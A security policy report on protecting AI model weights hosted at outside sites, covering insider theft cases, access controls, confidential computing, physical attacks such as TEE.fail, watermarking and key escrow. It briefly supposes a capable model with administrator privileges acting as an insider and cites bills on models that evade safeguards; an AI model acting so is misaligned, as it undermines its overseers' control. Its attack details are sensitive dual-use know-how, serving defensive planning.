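Edward Snowden passed the American government's most demanding background checks. In 2013 he was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, where he had earlier worked as a system administrator. He copied a large number of secret files, more than 1.5 million by a congressional committee's disputed estimate, and flew to Hong Kong. The agency learned what had happened to the files when newspapers began publishing them that June. The United States charged him with espionage, but he has lived in Russia ever since.

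Edward Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii that was less well protected than headquarters, although the files were available at both. American officials told Reuters in October 2013 that the agency had bought software to detect leaks by insiders but hadn't yet installed it in Hawaii, because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it properly. Anyone who adds a site to hold model weights may face the same problem.

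Jack Teixeira, a young airman who looked after computer networks at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, had a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he posted secret intelligence to friends on the chat service Discord, at first by typing it out and later by photographing printed pages. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the pictures had spread across the internet, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence and looking up material he didn't need. They told him to stop, but some deliberately failed to report the full extent of his behavior to security officials.

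Teixeira's supervisors knew of the warning signs and kept them within the unit, and the same could happen at an organisation that holds a copy of a model. Nobody could steal the weights on paper, as he stole documents, because at three kilobytes a page, a one-terabyte file would fill more than 300 million pages.

Joshua Schulte's theft from the CIA is less famous but resembles a theft of weights much more closely. Schulte was a programmer who helped build the agency's hacking tools on an isolated network. In April 2016, during a feud with colleagues and managers, he copied a backup of the whole collection using administrator privileges he was no longer supposed to have. He then deleted log files to hide the theft. The CIA found out when WikiLeaks published the material in March 2017. Schulte is serving 40 years for this and other crimes.

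The CIA's review put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that includes the likely size of a frontier model. It found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable media. According to the review, if Schulte had quietly given the tools to a foreign state, the CIA might still not have known. The files were large, valuable and useful to anyone who had them, and they were stored on a network with no route to the internet. Developers should therefore not assume that an air gap is enough to prevent the theft of model weights.

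### How the owners found out

| Case | Time from first copying to discovery | How the owner found out |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | About a week from release | Somebody posted the files |
| Miqu | Unknown | Somebody posted the file |
| Ding | 19 months | A tip |
| Li (alleged) | Less than three weeks | The company's logs |
| Mythos Preview (use only) | About two weeks | Not public; the press reported it at about the same time |
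| Snowden | Roughly a year | Newspapers |
| Teixeira | More than a year | Pictures spread online |
| Schulte | 11 months | WikiLeaks |

In five of the eight cases, the owner found out because the material became public. Only Li's employer says its own monitoring uncovered the main theft. Somebody who steals weights for an intelligence service or a rival company would not publish them, so the owner would lose the most common way of finding out.

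The table somewhat exaggerates this pattern. A company that catches an employee copying files on the first day usually dismisses them quietly, and the case never becomes public. The table therefore includes too few cases of successful monitoring, and it omits thefts that nobody has noticed.

### Measured insider rates

These cases can't be used to calculate how often people with access misuse it, because nobody has published how many people had access and didn't. Two leaks of weights would imply a much higher rate if 50 people had the files than if 50,000 did. The cases also don't show whether insiders are a bigger danger than outsiders. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data in May 2026. Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development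 kit, so the group didn't need an insider's help.

Two measurements from other fields do have a denominator, at least roughly. Katherine Herbig, who studied espionage for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Some of them never held a clearance, and the number of people who did has varied, but with four million cleared people the rate would be:

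209 people ÷ 69 years ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 0.8 per million each year

Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks data inside companies, reported in 2022 that about 9% of the 1.4 million workers it studied had moved sensitive data somewhere they shouldn't within six months.

Over the same period, Cyberhaven's rate is more than 100,000 times Herbig's. Herbig's figure is far too low as an estimate of the risk that an administrator copies a file, because it covers only people whom the authorities identified as having committed the most serious offences. Cyberhaven's is far too high, because it includes people who sent a spreadsheet to their personal email to finish it at home. The company also profits from concern about such leaks. People are unlikely to copy a terabyte of weights by accident or to catch up on work. But weights, unlike most spreadsheets, might interest a foreign intelligence service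 enough for it to bribe or threaten the person who holds them.

The one-in-a-thousand figure used earlier lies between the two, but that doesn't make it an estimate. A developer that needs a planning number should try several and see whether its decision changes. At one in 100,000, the 40 administrators add about 0.04% a year to the site's theft risk, which hardly matters. At one in a hundred, they add 33%, and the developer should refuse the site unless it can reduce the number of administrators or what each can do alone.

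### Controls that fit the cases

Hosts mention vetting more often than any other control, but Snowden, Teixeira and Schulte had all passed it. Vetting would also be hard to extend to developers. Thiergart argues that American clearances take too long for the AI industry, that a very high proportion of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and that strict government-style compartments would slow research too much. Controls that limit what any one person can do are more practical at an extra site, where a small team runs a finished model without needing to experiment with it.

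| Control | Case it fits | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve each copy | Schulte | The second person may approve without checking |
| No interactive access to the weights | Schulte, Miqu | Somebody still has to repair the machines |
| Ban on removable media | Snowden, Schulte | Ding used the network |
| Logs the host can't edit | Schulte | Logs are useless if nobody reads them |
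| Extra checks when somebody resigns | Li | Ding started 19 months before he resigned |

With two-person approval, software refuses to copy or decrypt the weights until a second administrator agrees. The NSA announced such a rule for its system administrators within weeks of Snowden's leaks. If 40 administrators each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dishonest in a given year, and a theft now needs two of them, there are 780 possible pairs:

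780 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.08%

That is a fiftieth of the 4% risk without the rule. But it assumes that the honest administrators examine every request. If they approve one improper request in ten without examining it, the risk falls only to about 0.4%. Colleagues do each other favours, as the scanned badge at Google shows. According to a 2014 NSA memo, a civilian employee typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, without knowing that he could capture it. The second approver should therefore come from another team, or preferably another organisation, and have to write down why the copy is necessary.

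Removing interactive access means nobody can open a command line on a machine that holds decrypted weights. Administrators instead get a short menu for restarting the model, reading the machine's temperature and error counts, and installing updates that the developer has signed. None of these commands copies a file, which is all the Miqu employee needed to do, so this restriction would have stopped him or her. If a machine fails so badly that the menu stops working, the host should wipe it and reload the weights under two-person approval rather than let an engineer log in to investigate.

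Bans on removable media address the simplest kind of theft. According to the US Department of Justice, an engineer named Gong moved thousands of files from a work laptop to three personal storage devices within a month in 2023. He moved more than 1,800 of the files after accepting a job with a competitor. They included designs for sensors that detect missile launches, and Gong was sentenced to nearly four years. Blocking the laptop's ports would have forced him to find another route. Sites that hold weights can't ban drives completely, because updates may arrive on them. They can read incoming drives on a dedicated machine that can't write to them, and destroy each drive after use.

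A log protects the developer only if the people whose actions it records can't change it. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry changes every hash after it. Once a day the host sends the latest hash to the developer. The hash is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the log's contents, so even a disconnected site could pass it on by telephone, if its security officers agree. If an administrator rewrites entries the hash covers, the log will no longer match the hash the developer holds. This method can't detect an event that the machine never recorded, so the logging software itself needs protection from the administrators.

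Somebody also has to read the log. Google's records already contained Ding's uploads when the tip arrived, but the company hadn't looked at them. Reading the log is easier at a small site, because administrators should rarely touch the weights. If the contract allows four copies a year, a fifth triggers an alarm without anyone having to judge whether it looks suspicious.

The same restrictions should apply to software agents that help run a site, because a capable model with an administrator's privileges might act as an insider.

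All of these controls depend on a loyal host. A ministry's leaders could supply both approvals and unlock the ports themselves, and the daily hash check might reveal the copy only after it had been made. A developer that worries about the host's leaders needs controls built into the machine that those leaders cannot override.

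## Running the weights on hardware the host cannot read

Confidential computing is the main candidate for such a control. It means running a program in protected hardware that the machine's operator should be unable to read. The host's staff can send prompts to the model but never see the weights unencrypted.

As of 2026, hardware designed to stop the host from reading the weights protects them well against a hacker on the network or an administrator at a keyboard, but much less well against a host that can physically open the machine. It also complicates continuity, because somebody has to control the key.

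### From an encrypted file to a running model

The fullest public design is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). (Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular.) The paper sets out principles for such a system and doesn't say that Anthropic serves Claude this way. The process has six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site.
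2. The host starts a protected program on its server. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives. It also turns off the tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program.
3. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads. The processor puts the hash in a report and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The AI chips produce a similar report. Engineers call this attestation.
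4. The program sends the reports to a key server, with a public key it has just created. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the program can unlock it.
5. The key server checks the signatures and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it locks the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it back.
6. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loads them onto the AI chips.

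The host relays all of these messages but can't decrypt the one that contains the key. The site repeats steps 2 to 6 every time the model restarts.

The protected program can read the weights, so the developer needs to be sure that it has no command for exporting them. The customer worries that the program might send prompts to the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting both sides read the source code and build the program independently. If the two results are identical, neither side has added anything. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* likewise says that attestation must be mutual, so the customer should check the program before sending it any prompts.

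### Who the developer still has to trust

The developer no longer has to trust the host to keep the weights secret, but the host can still switch the machine off. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the platform's operator responsible for keeping the system available and says the operator should never have unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

This arrangement largely shifts trust from the host to the chip makers. Intel or AMD makes the processor and Nvidia usually makes the AI chips, and a design flaw or a stolen signing key at any of them could let somebody forge a report. Some customers also pay an outside service to check the reports. Cohere's encrypted hosting service, for example, uses Intel Trust Authority, according to the company's *Confidential Computing Primer*. If the processor is also Intel's, Intel is checking reports about its own hardware.

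The protected program may contain Linux, AI libraries and other code that neither side wrote. When somebody finds a serious flaw in that code, the developer has to take the affected version of the program off the approved list. Otherwise an attacker can start that version, receive the key in the normal way and exploit the flaw. But a disconnected site might wait 45 days for the replacement, as in the earlier example of slow patching. If the developer removes the old version at once, the site can't restart its model until the new one arrives.

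Control over the key server's rules matters most, because anyone who can edit them could approve a program that writes the weights to a drive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the server. A cloud company's key service is the easiest to use, but the company could misuse it, as could a thief who takes over the developer's account there. A server that the developer builds and runs avoids this risk but is difficult to build securely. The third option puts the key server inside the protected hardware, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively mandating this option. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model needs to start.

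### What current Nvidia chips protect

In protected mode, Nvidia's chips encrypt the traffic between the server's processor and each AI chip. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, also encrypts the links between the AI chips in a server.

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the AI chip's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, say that the chip restricts access to this memory but holds the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every step of output would be far too slow. The second account is more convincing because it gives an engineering reason, while the first comes from a performance study that didn't examine security. If it is right, someone who could probe the memory directly would find usable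 weights. Probing it is difficult because the memory is sealed into the same package as the chip, whereas a server's ordinary memory comes on modules that anyone can unplug.

A server with eight B200s has 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion weights, and a three-terabyte file would need three servers. Asad and Grunseid report that the fast direct link between AI chips in different servers doesn't work in protected mode, so data has to go through the processors instead. They didn't measure the effect on performance. Jain and colleagues add that a single unprotected machine breaks the guarantee for the whole group. They describe Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, as the largest system that can protect all its internal links.

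Asad and Grunseid measured how much protection slows a model down by running the same models on the same eight-chip server with protection on and off. The table shows the loss in output per second with protection on. The number of simultaneous requests is roughly what engineers call the batch size.

| Model and conditions | Chips | Simultaneous requests | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 16 | 34.4% |
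| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 64 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 4 | 32 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 8 | 32 | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 8 | 128 | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | 32 | 14.4% |

MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion weights. Its long answers ran to 2,048 tokens and its short ones to 256. Jain and colleagues cite tests from 2024 and 2025 in which the added delay was roughly 10% to 20%. Well-tuned software has since added much less delay than that, though untuned software can still add much more.

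In the slow cases the AI chip spends much of its time waiting. Each instruction from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a test of a model with nine billion weights and a batch size of eight, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of output:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Protection made each step about 50% longer than the 4.5 milliseconds it took without protection. Sending the instructions in one bundle removes most of this delay. Using several chips adds a second delay, because they have to encrypt the data they send each other. They exchange most of that data while processing the prompt, so this second delay is smaller per word when the answer is long.

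A tax office that uses a model to sort letters gets very short answers, so it should plan for a loss nearer 14% than 3%. A site with 100 servers would need three or four more to make up for a 3% loss, and 64 more to make up for a 39% loss.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures, and they tested only one server. But they published the bad results as well as the good ones, and they changed only the protection setting, which made the comparison fair. Training loses more performance than serving, about 10% to 13% in their recommended format, but a site that only runs a finished model can ignore this.

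### Gemini on customers' premises

The clearest example of a closed frontier model running this way outside its developer's data centres is Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. In April 2026, Nvidia announced that Gemini was in preview there on Blackwell chips with confidential computing. Google Cloud lists eight-chip B200 systems from Dell among the supported hardware. The cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini from its own data centres in April 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

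Marketing for these products mostly stresses the privacy of the customer's prompts, but the hardware is also supposed to protect Google from the customer, as IT-Online noted in its report on the original announcement. An appliance with no outside connection can't get permission from a key server at Google when it restarts, so something inside the building has to release the key. The contract should specify what releases the key and who can change the rules for releasing it.

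*AI Security Priorities* says that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to their cloud service, as are Amazon and Anthropic. This would protect GPT and Claude from the cloud companies' staff, but it would not put copies at customers' sites. Some developers of more specialised models already offer on-site copies. ElevenLabs, which makes speech models, says that key-release software from Fortanix lets governments, hospitals and banks run its models on their own servers.

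### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processors that confidential computing depends on. All three require someone to open the server and put a small device between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older servers) | About $50 | Memory protection on Intel and AMD processors |
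| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Secrecy of an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current servers) | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of an Intel attestation key and of keys inside protected AMD programs |

TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks because it works on current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of the attack equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

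The weakness is that the processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same result, so an observer can learn from repetition without breaking the cipher. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover a secret key that Intel's attestation reports depend on, from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a false report for any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia report from a different machine as coming from their own, and ran AI programs that appeared to be protected but weren't.

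A false report would pass the check in step 5, so the key server would send the key to an ordinary program, which could save the decrypted model weights to a drive. The researchers didn't steal a closed model, but no later check in the six steps would stop someone who tried.

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix this. Intel (2025) replied that the work doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues cite Intel as saying that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel's list of affected products includes the Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used in their test server.

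The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where the cloud company keeps strangers away from the machines and would lose its business if it attacked its own customers. It is much harder to accept when a government hosts the weights in its own building. The host employs the guards and controls the operating system, so it meets both conditions for the attack from the start. It can also buy a similar server and practise on it for as long as it likes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND expects protected hardware at SL4 and SL5 to resist physical attacks, something ordinary servers with these processors do not do.

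Chuang and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. A key server can check that a machine is in a known, secure data centre, or it can accept only processors on a list. For a hosted copy, the developer could record the identity of every processor before delivery. The host then couldn't use a key taken from another machine, and would have to tamper with a server on the list. Seals, cameras that the developer can monitor and unannounced inspections would make the developer more likely to detect the tampering, though perhaps only after the weights had been stolen.

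Confidential computing still greatly reduces the danger from individual insiders. At the earlier illustrative rate of one in a thousand, a site's 40 administrators added a risk of about 4% a year. Suppose that only four of them can enter the server room alone:

1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4%

An employee like the one who leaked Miqu would also find no usable file to copy. But the calculation doesn't cover the case where a minister orders all four to help.

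### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to protect model weights in the AI chip's unencrypted memory. Ordinary software stores the weights there in long unbroken stretches, so someone who copies the memory can easily reconstruct the model. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters the weights in two-megabyte pieces. It also fills the link to the processor with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it. The software that runs the model keeps a map of the pieces, so the model works as usual.

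Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. They measured no slowdown in normal use as long as the software reshuffled the pieces only about once every 1,000 steps. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add about 18 minutes for a one-terabyte model.

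The result for 64 megabytes is less impressive than it looks. The simulated thief tried the pieces in one order after another until the model gave a known answer, and 32 pieces have a huge number of possible orders:

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

A more skilful thief might work out from the numbers themselves which pieces belong together and skip most of that search. The researchers didn't test this.

CloakLM also assumes that the operating system and drivers are trustworthy. A ministry that administers its own servers controls both, so it could read the map. The method suits a developer that rents machines in a data centre and worries about other tenants. At a customer's site, it would make sense only inside a protected program, where the host can't see the map. Jain and colleagues call the two methods complementary but tested CloakLM on its own.

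### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing the ordinary server with a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case. The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands, enough to take in a prompt and return text. The weights would go into memory that accepts data only once and has no route to the outside. If somebody tried to open the case, the module would erase its secrets.

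Banks already keep keys in devices of this kind, called hardware security modules. Those contain fairly simple chips, whereas a weight module would need the computing power of a full AI chip, and the cooling and electricity to run it. The agenda suggests aiming for a slowdown of less than 10% and describes a finished module as several years from production. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance that could withstand the most capable states.

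Such a module would be the first real defense against a host that owns the building. It would not stop users from training an imitation on the model's answers, which the agenda treats as an unsolved problem. It could also make continuity worse, because a clumsy repair might erase the only copy at the site. The customer would therefore need at least one spare. The agenda leaves open who would create and hold the keys.

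### Who should control the key

In Nvidia's reference design for on-premises hosting, the model's developer controls the keys. This protects the developer best, but it also lets the developer refuse to release the keys.

A refusal doesn't stop a model that is already running, because the weights are in memory. It takes effect at the next restart, which a power cut might cause the same night or a software update a month later, so a customer can't plan around it. In June 2026, a site of this kind could have kept its model through all 18 days of the export order or lost it on the first evening.

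A customer that holds the key can keep the model running, but it can also decrypt the weights on any computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the assurance fails whenever anyone other than the model's owner controls the key server and is restrained only by software rules. Several compromises exist between giving the customer the key and leaving it with the owner.

One is a time-limited key. The protected program runs for 90 days and then stops unless it has received a signed renewal from the developer. How much continuity this gives depends on how often the developer renews. If each renewal comes only when the last one expires, an interruption at a random moment leaves the customer with anything from 0 to 90 days. The chance of outlasting an 18-day order is:

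(90 − 18) ÷ 90 = 80%

If the developer instead grants a fresh 90 days every 30 days, the customer always has at least:

90 − 30 = 60 days

A renewal is a short signed message, so a courier could bring one every month even to a disconnected site. But this continuity also means that the developer takes longer to shut the model off. If the developer discovers the day after a renewal that the customer is using the model to attack a neighbour's power grid, the model can keep running for another 89 days.

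The program also needs a clock that the host can't turn back. A connected site can fetch signed time messages from outside, but a disconnected one needs a tamper-resistant clock in the server, which the developer should install and inspect.

A third party could run the key server instead, under release conditions like those in an escrow agreement. The third party would keep renewing the key if the developer went bankrupt, and stop if an arbitrator found misuse. It wouldn't need a copy of the weights, and several holders could share the key, as with an escrow deposit.

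The third party's location affects which government can control it. A server in the United States would be subject to the same orders as the developer, and one in the customer's capital would be subject to the customer's government. A company in another country, with no parent company in either of those two, would be harder for both governments to control, although American export rules might still apply to it.

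A third party works best with a time-limited key. The earlier escrow timetable took 69 days, but 14 of those were for installing the model, which is already running here:

69 − 14 = 55 days

With monthly renewals the customer always has at least 60 days, so the third party could reach a decision before the model stops.

The last option is for the developer to install the key permanently in the site's hardware, which releases it only to the approved program. No outsider can then stop the model by refusing a renewal, but the developer has no way to respond to misuse remotely. This is also difficult to do on current servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some protected programs have no lasting storage of their own, so the key may have to stay in the memory of a program that never stops. A power cut would then erase it, unless another server at the site also had it. And because a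 security fix would change the approved program, the customer couldn't install one without the developer's approval.

| Who controls the key | If the developer stops cooperating | If the developer discovers misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, at every restart | The model runs until the next restart | The same |
| Developer, with a 90-day key renewed monthly | The model runs for another 60 to 90 days | The same |
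| Third party, with the same 90-day key | The model keeps running if the third party renews | The model stops within 90 days if the third party agrees |
| The site's hardware | The model runs until the hardware fails | The developer has no remote remedy |
| Customer | The model runs on any suitable machine | The developer has no remote remedy, and the customer can copy the weights |

The 90-day key held by a third party is probably the best compromise for a bank or a friendly ministry, which mainly fears a bankruptcy or a dispute lasting a few months. An army that expects to lose contact with its suppliers for a year needs the key in its own hardware.

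Under any of these arrangements, the customer should also ask whether the attestation checks depend on an online service run by Intel, AMD or Nvidia. If they do, an order to one of those companies could stop the model from restarting even if the developer and the third party are willing to help. The site needs its own copy of the certificates used for the checks, and its disconnection test should include a full restart.

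An expiry date also restricts only the protected program, not weights that someone has already extracted. The encrypted file stays on the customer's drives after the key expires. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could store such a file for years, until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

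## Tracking, updating and withdrawing copies

A developer can only update, inspect or withdraw the copies it knows about, so it needs to keep a list of them, starting with the first delivery. It is easy to forget an encrypted file that stays on a customer's drive after its key expires, and even easier to forget its backups.

### The register

The table shows what the register should record about each copy, with an invented example.

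| Field | Example entry | What the developer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 5.1, with the file's hash | Finding every site that needs a fix |
| Site | Finance ministry, server room B | Sending inspectors; knowing whose law applies |
| Administrator | A contractor, with six named people | Knowing who could copy the file |
| Key holder | An escrow agent in a third country | Knowing who can stop the model |
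| Purpose | Checking tax returns | Recognising a use outside the contract |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | Starting the withdrawal on time |
| Last inspection | 14 October 2026 | Noticing sites that nobody has visited |

One line per site isn't enough, because a site usually holds several files. Servers often keep the weights on a local drive so that they can restart quickly. Take the earlier example of three developers with four copies each on classified networks, and suppose that each copy has ten servers, one central store and two backups:

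12 copies × (10 + 1 + 2) = 156 files

Backups are the easiest copies to miss, because software makes them automatically and a different team may run that software. The simplest remedy is to exclude the weights from routine backups, since the developer can deliver them again. A site that can't wait for another delivery can keep one spare copy, listed separately in the register.

Updates also leave copies behind. A site that receives a new version every three months and deletes nothing will have 12 versions after three years. It makes sense to keep the previous version for about 30 days, in case the new one fails, and then erase it.

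Fine-tuned versions of a model need their own entries, with a link to the original. A fine-tuned model usually has a new name and always has a new hash, so a search for the original file won't find it. The same applies to a version that the customer has compressed to fit on cheaper chips.

A thief could use the full register to pick the weakest site. Each host should therefore see only its own entries.

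### A different watermark in every copy

If a leaked model appears online, the register lists the copies it could have come from. The developer can narrow that list if it has watermarked each copy, which means slightly altering some of the weights in a hidden pattern unique to that copy.

Brown and colleagues, whose experiments showed how far a thief could compress a model, also tested a watermark of this kind. It holds a 128-bit message giving the time and origin of the copy, such as a data centre or server. They hid it in a single layer, assuming that other layers would behave similarly.

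To embed the message, the developer chooses many weights at random and keeps their positions secret. Each bit gets its own random pattern of plus and minus signs across those weights. The developer writes a one by shifting each chosen weight slightly in the direction of its sign, and a zero by shifting it in the opposite direction. To read the bit, the developer multiplies each chosen weight by its sign and adds up the results. The original weights are unrelated to the pattern, so they mostly cancel out, while the shifts accumulate.

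At the strength Brown and colleagues chose, a watermark spread over a million weights would nudge each one by 0.6% of the weights' typical size for each bit. In units of that typical size, the sum contains:

From the nudges: 1,000,000 × 0.006 = 6,000

From the original weights: about √1,000,000 = 1,000

The signal is six times as strong as the noise. The full message, including error-correction bits, needs 640 overlapping patterns. Together, they change each chosen weight by about 15% of a typical weight's size.

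After ordinary fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the watermark's bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message. Once the weights were loaded, computing a watermark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia chip, so a server could add a new one every time it starts the model. That would narrow the source of a leak to one machine and a range of dates.

The watermark probably has little effect on quality, because Brown and colleagues adjusted the nudges so that, to a first approximation, they would not change the layer's performance on a sample of text. However, the researchers give no exam scores for a watermarked model.

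Deliberate removal is a bigger worry, and the researchers didn't test it. In their simulated theft, they repaired a compressed model by training it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. They don't report whether the watermark would survive that much training. A thief with copies from two sites could also compare them, find the weights that differ and scramble them. For now, watermarks are much better evidence against a careless leaker than against an intelligence service.

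In the Miqu leak, a careless leaker released a watermarked copy of a Mistral model. According to VentureBeat, the company's chief executive blamed a customer's employee within days, but he didn't say that the watermark had identified the customer. The case therefore shows that a developer used a watermark, but not that it worked. Identifying the source also didn't contain the leak. Somebody had already published a version converted back to more precise numbers, and the chief executive responded to the original post by suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

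A watermark prevents a leak only by deterring people who know it is there. The developer also needs the leaked weights to read it, so it can't be read if a thief keeps the file private or lets others use the model only over the internet. The watermark identifies a site or a server, so the developer still needs the site's logs to find the person responsible.

### What the developer loses at a disconnected site

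The developer can't see the prompts sent to a model at a disconnected site, and somebody has to install each new safety filter there by hand. If a courier brings updates every three months, a new way around the filters could work there for up to three months after the developer has blocked it everywhere else.

Changes to the model, such as disabled filters, are also harder to discover. An inspector can compare the running file's hash with the one in the register and try prompts that the filters should block. These checks only show what one machine was running that day, so the customer could still have a modified version on another.

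Customers have good reasons for wanting this privacy. A ministry's prompts may reveal whom it is investigating or what it will offer in a negotiation. If a foreign developer logs those prompts, courts in its country could obtain them and hackers could steal them. Customers also worry that a developer will profit from their information. Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* reports that a Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would bar contractors from training commercial products on Pentagon information.

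A forced update could replace the model version that a hospital has validated, or add a stricter filter that stops a cyber defence team from analysing malware. Updates can also carry malicious code or change which tasks the model will perform.

A contract can meet most of these objections by treating filters and weights separately. The customer tests security fixes and filter updates on its own work, installs them by a deadline, and can go back to the previous version for a limited time if something breaks. The customer decides when to change the weights.

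The customer can check for misuse without sharing its prompts with the developer. Reviewers from outside the department that uses the model can read a sample of the prompts, and the customer then sends the developer only monthly counts by category. This works against a rogue official but not against a government that has approved the misuse.

Someone who sees misuse inside a closed site also needs a place to report it. A House draft for the annual defence bill would create one at the Pentagon. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's alert, says that an official would manage reports of AI incidents and that service members, civilian employees and contractors could make protected disclosures. The reports would help the developer only if the Pentagon passed them on.

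### The October 2026 Senate bill

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make large AI suppliers give the Pentagon much of the information that belongs in a good register of copies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their model weights, any theft or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted.

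The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write the regulations. Companies would then have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of realising that the problem was material.

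As of early December 2026, the bill is still a proposal, with no reported vote. Congress has considered similar ideas before. Gillibrand's broader bill on military AI, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), went to the Armed Services Committee on 2 June. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it would require contractors to report incidents including weight theft. A House proposal from the same month, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), was much weaker. It would have the secretary issue guidance on insider threats, but contractors would not have to follow it.

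Requiring companies to report who can access the weights would probably do more good than the 72-hour rule. The 72 hours start only when the company discovers a theft, and Google took 19 months to discover Ding's theft. Having to certify a list of the people with access every 90 days would make a company keep one. But for a copy on a classified network, the developer would need the government or the cloud company to tell it who the administrators are.

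The duties Vincent describes also apply only to the company, which owes them to the Pentagon. If someone stole weights from a government site, the developer would still depend on its contract to be told about the theft.

### Withdrawing a copy

A developer may want a copy back because the contract has ended, a new version has replaced it or the customer has misused it. The withdrawal has five steps:

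1. The key holder stops renewing the key and destroys it, and the administrators shut down the servers so that no decrypted weights remain in memory.
2. The site stops its automatic backups and lists every drive that has ever held the weights.
3. Staff erase or destroy those drives.
4. They look for leftovers in old backups, fine-tuned versions, test machines and failed drives awaiting disposal.
5. The people who did the work sign for each drive, and the developer compares their certificates with the register.

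NIST, the American standards agency, set out three ways of removing data in a July 2025 draft of its guidelines.

| Method | What happens | Does it suit weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Software overwrites all the storage a user can reach | No, because it can miss parts of a modern drive |
| Purge | The drive's own erase commands, or destruction of its key, put the data beyond the reach of even an advanced laboratory | Yes, if the site wants to reuse the drive |
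| Destroy | Staff melt or burn the drive, for example | Yes, and it may be the only option for a broken drive |

Overwriting falls short because flash drives contain more storage than they show to the user. In NIST's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes offers only 900:

1,024 − 900 = 124 gigabytes

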